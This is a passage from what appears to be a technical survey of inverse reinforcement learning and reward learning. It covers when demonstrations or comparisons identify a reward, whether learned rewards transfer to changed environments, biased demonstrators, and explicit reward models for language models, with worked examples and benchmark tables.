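The ambiguity arises because an action's Q-value combines its immediate reward with the value of what follows. We can separate these by watching two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors γ. Suppose one exit ends the task, while another leads to a room where the agent collects a reward z on the next step. Let d be the immediate reward for taking the second exit minus that for taking the first. For a soft-optimal agent, β times the log-odds of choosing the second exit equals d + γz. If this is 0.4 for an agent with γ = 0.9, we can't tell whether the agent likes the exit itself or the room. If we also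 see that it is 0 for an agent with γ = 0.5, then z must be 1 and d must be −0.5.

Cao and colleagues prove that knowing the exact policies for two discount factors, or for two environments in which the actions lead to sufficiently different states, usually determines the reward up to a constant. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

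A deadline can also help the learner infer the reward. On the last step, the agent's choice depends only on the immediate rewards of the available actions and a final reward. If the learner knows the final reward, it can work out from that choice how the immediate rewards differ. It can then learn the rest of the reward from the agent's earlier behaviour, provided that the reward doesn't change over time and the agent can reach the various states in enough different ways.

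Without extra data, the learner can assume, as Dvijotham and Todorov do, that the reward depends only on the state. Differences between log-ratios then depend only on the values of the next states. This works if all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the corridor, the start and the middle are linked because an agent at the start can stay there or go to the middle.

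Suppose instead that every move takes the agent from group A to group B or back. Adding c to every reward in A and subtracting c/γ from every reward in B would leave behaviour unchanged, so the reward would remain ambiguous. Links alone aren't enough either, because an environment with only one action can have all its states linked, but watching an agent there reveals nothing about the reward. Cao and colleagues criticise Fu and colleagues' version of this condition for being vague about actions.

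### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards each kind of data leaves indistinguishable, given unlimited data from one environment:

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| A soft-optimal policy | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes |
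| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to steps that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Changes to impossible steps only |

The first row includes Cao and colleagues' result, since choosing V amounts to choosing a potential. The second ambiguity in that row arises because Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state. If an action leads to a red or a blue room with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either room has the same average as 2 for red and 0 for blue, so the agent behaves the same way.

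Comparisons of arbitrary stretches do so well partly because the stretches can differ in length. The difference in length determines the constant that comparisons between equally long segments cannot determine. But the result also requires that people compare summed rewards and that their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

The ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. For example, if the aim is to find an optimal policy in the same environment, any reward in the first row's class works. Combining two kinds of data narrows the class only if each excludes rewards that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data have similar ambiguities within one environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

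### Do learned rewards transfer?

Suppose an agent at a junction can go left to a square and from there to a goal with a reward of 1, or right to a dead end. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values at the junction are 0.9 for left and 0 for right, so the advantages are 0 and −0.9. Now suppose left leads to the dead end and right leads towards the goal. An agent that relies on the learned advantages still goes left, while one that knows the reward and plans again goes right.

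This is the argument for learning rewards, but it depends on which reward IRL found. A reward of 1 for going left at the junction and 0 for everything else explains the original behaviour just as well. An agent that planned with that reward after the swap would go left too.

A table of state values would also work after this change. A is still worth 1 and the dead end 0, so an agent that knows where each exit now leads can choose correctly. The table would fail if someone blocked the passage between A and the goal, whereas an agent with the correct reward could look for another route.

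Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, then for any state and action whose outcomes change in a new environment, the data place no limit on the expected reward in that environment. For example, if a switch always opens a door during training, the reward for flipping it and finding the door still shut never affects behaviour, so the learner can assign that reward any value. If the switch later jams, the expected reward for flipping it depends on that value.

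Fu and colleagues tried to make rewards transfer by restricting their form. They split AIRL's score into two trained functions:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The second part can absorb any shaping, which leaves g as the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that if transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are linked, then g equals the true reward and h equals the optimal value function, each up to a constant. In the swapped-exits example, g would reward being at the goal and couldn't reward turning left.

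The first tests used random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. When the reward could depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than random in the new environment.

The next test was a maze in which a wall forced the agent to go round on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only the state-only version consistently reached the goal. The other IRL versions learned rewards for following the old path, which the wall now blocked.

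In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. These are the scores with the damaged body, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL | 130.3 |
| An earlier adversarial method, state-only | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −58.8 |

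The agent with AIRL's reward learned to turn its body and crawl forward on its hind legs. GAIL's policy, which was near-optimal on the intact robot, didn't move forward at all. The result is striking, although AIRL's score was only about 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. The comparison with GAIL is also uneven, because only the AIRL agent practiced with the damaged body.

Preventing the reward from depending on actions can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions and 892 when it couldn't. The true reward in this task may depend on more than the current state.

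There is little evidence for transfer. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reused Fu and colleagues' environments and reported that no other IRL method was known to have shown transfer in continuous control. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that learned a cost function for footholds from demonstrations, which its planner could then use to choose footsteps on new terrain. The terrain changed, but presumably the way the robot moved did not, so the transfer was easier than with a damaged leg.

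### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All these results assume that the learner knows how the expert turns rewards into actions. Maximum-entropy IRL treats suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which suits an expert who sometimes slips when carrying out an action. But as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, human demonstrations are rarely optimal, and their errors rarely follow the assumed pattern exactly.

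Impatience is one such bias. Suppose a person can have a reward of 0.6 now or 1 a step later. If her discount factor is 0.5, the later reward is worth only 0.5 to her, so she takes the 0.6. A learner that is given the first reward and assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the later one is below 0.67.

False beliefs can cause larger errors. If she believes that the exits have swapped when they haven't, she will go right every time. IRL with an accurate map infers that she wants to reach the dead end. The log-ratio of a cloned policy makes the same mistake by giving a high advantage to going right. More demonstrations only make both methods more confident, because her error is the same each time.

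An explicit reward can carry a demonstrator's mistake into new situations. If she turns into a dead end, a cloned policy repeats the mistake at that junction, but an agent that has learned to value dead ends may look for them elsewhere. But a designer who sees a high reward on a dead end might notice the problem.

If the learner knew the demonstrator's map was wrong, it could infer the correct reward by planning with that map. The demonstrations alone can't show whether she wants to reach the goal but has a bad map, or likes dead ends. Asking her to compare the two outcomes would show which is true, as long as she sees where each route ends. If she sees only the first step of each route, her answer will reflect the same false belief.

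### Explicit rewards for language models

The argument about changing environments is weak for language models, because adding a word to a text always has the same result, except when the model uses tools such as search engines. The main reasons to learn an explicit reward are that it can score the model's own answers and may generalise better than a policy's log-ratios.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, learn a reward from demonstrations alone. In theory, they look for the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the demonstrations most probable, with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. In practice, each round has two steps:

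1. The current model answers the prompts, and a reward model learns to score each demonstration above the model's own answer, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. Reinforcement learning, or a similar method, trains the model on this reward.

With unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward, the theoretical version would recover the log-ratio of the whole answer plus a constant for each prompt, so any advantage over log-ratios must come from approximation. Razin and colleagues' comparison of implicit and explicit reward models showed that a separate reward network can generalise differently from a policy.

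Zeng and colleagues applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using the UltraChat dialogues as demonstrations. These are the reward models' accuracies on RewardBench, where a model must pick the better of two answers. SPIN also learns from demonstrations, but its reward is implicit in the policy:

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
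| Fine-tuned starting model | 37.3% | 50.1% | 62.2% | 74.1% | 55.9% |
| SPIN, round 1 | 31.0% | 55.7% | 61.7% | 26.8% | 43.8% |
| Explicit reward, round 1 | 83.4% | 58.6% | 50.2% | 81.7% | 68.5% |
| Explicit reward, round 2 | 79.6% | 62.7% | 48.9% | 87.9% | 69.8% |

The explicit reward did much better overall, but its accuracy on safety fell to about chance. UltraChat probably contains few examples of refusing a harmful request, and a reward model trained only to prefer demonstrations can't learn a distinction that's missing from them. The policy's MT-Bench score also rose from 5.37 to 6.60 after two rounds, while SPIN's rose to 6.16 and then fell to 3.29.

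In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts from 10,000 demonstrations written by a larger model. GPT-4o judged the smaller model's summaries better than the larger model's 33% of the time, compared with 24% after supervised fine-tuning. However, the larger model had learned from human preferences, so the experiment used people's comparisons indirectly.

In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explicitly fit one reward function to both demonstrations and preferences. Each update of their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), raises the reward of a demonstration relative to the model's own answer, and the reward of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Between updates, reinforcement learning improves the policy. *Aligning Large Language Models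 with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the two kinds of data are easy to combine because learning from either means finding the reward that makes the data most probable.

The usual procedure fine-tunes on demonstrations first and then learns a reward from preferences. Li, Zeng and colleagues show that, in a simple setting, this amounts to adding two separately estimated rewards, even if one of them is based on little data. Suppose 80 of 100 demonstrations give answer A rather than B, but only one of four comparisons favours A. The usual procedure multiplies the odds from the demonstrations, 4 to 1, by the odds from the comparisons, 1 to 3, which gives A a probability of 57%. AIHF in effect pools the data, which gives (80 + 1)/(100 + 4), or 78%. The example assumes the same temperature throughout. A developer who distrusts the preferences could also reduce their influence by increasing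 the KL penalty.

They tested AIHF on Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 10,000 demonstrations and varying numbers of preferences. AIHF outscored the usual procedure at every ratio of demonstrations to preferences they tried. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 preferences, it also outperformed the alternatives across six benchmarks, and its reward model beat both DPO's implicit reward and a reward model trained on preferences alone.

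A test on simulated robots suggests why the demonstrations help. It used 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 preferences, but the preferences compared only low- and medium-quality behaviour. On Hopper, the average return was 3,560 for the demonstrations, 3,025 for the preferred behaviour and 2,345 for the rejected behaviour. Reinforcement learning with a reward learned from those preferences, which included no examples of excellent behaviour, failed to improve on a cloned policy. AIHF started from a random policy and did better, averaged over three runs.

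Mixing demonstrations with comparisons can help when data are limited, because each can cover answers that the other misses. It probably doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the reward. For complete answers to one prompt, soft-optimal demonstrations and noisy comparisons both determine the reward up to a constant. Neither excludes rewards that the other allows, so by Skalse and colleagues' result, combining them gains nothing when data are unlimited.

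### The approaches side by side

In this table, "transfer" refers to an environment where actions have different effects:

| Approach | Needs | Learns | Transfer | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Demonstrations | A policy | Repeats the old actions | Action probabilities |
| Log-ratios | A near-optimal policy and the right reference | Soft advantages | Generally fails | A score for each action, but not for the state |
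| Dvijotham and Todorov's method | Expert moves and known passive dynamics | State values and costs | Possible, by planning again with the costs | A map of values and costs |
| SQIL and IQ-Learn | Demonstrations, usually with practice | A Q-function | No guarantee | Q-values, on a scale that the method sets |
| Ratings and interventions | A person who watches the agent | Predicted ratings, proxy values or only a policy | Usually needs new feedback | Predicted ratings with TAMER, no values with COACH |
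| Pairwise preferences | Comparisons of behaviour | A reward or an advantage, depending on what people compare | Possible for a reward, not for an advantage | Scores for actions or whole answers |
| Progress labels | Timed recordings, sometimes with marked mistakes | Time left or fraction completed | Unreliable if the pace or route changes | A progress curve for each attempt |
| State-only AIRL | Demonstrations and practice | A reward and a value function | Works after new practice, if the true reward depends only on the state | A map of rewards |
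| Explicit rewards for language models | Demonstrations, with or without preferences, and repeated training | A reward for whole answers | Rarely relevant | A score for any answer |
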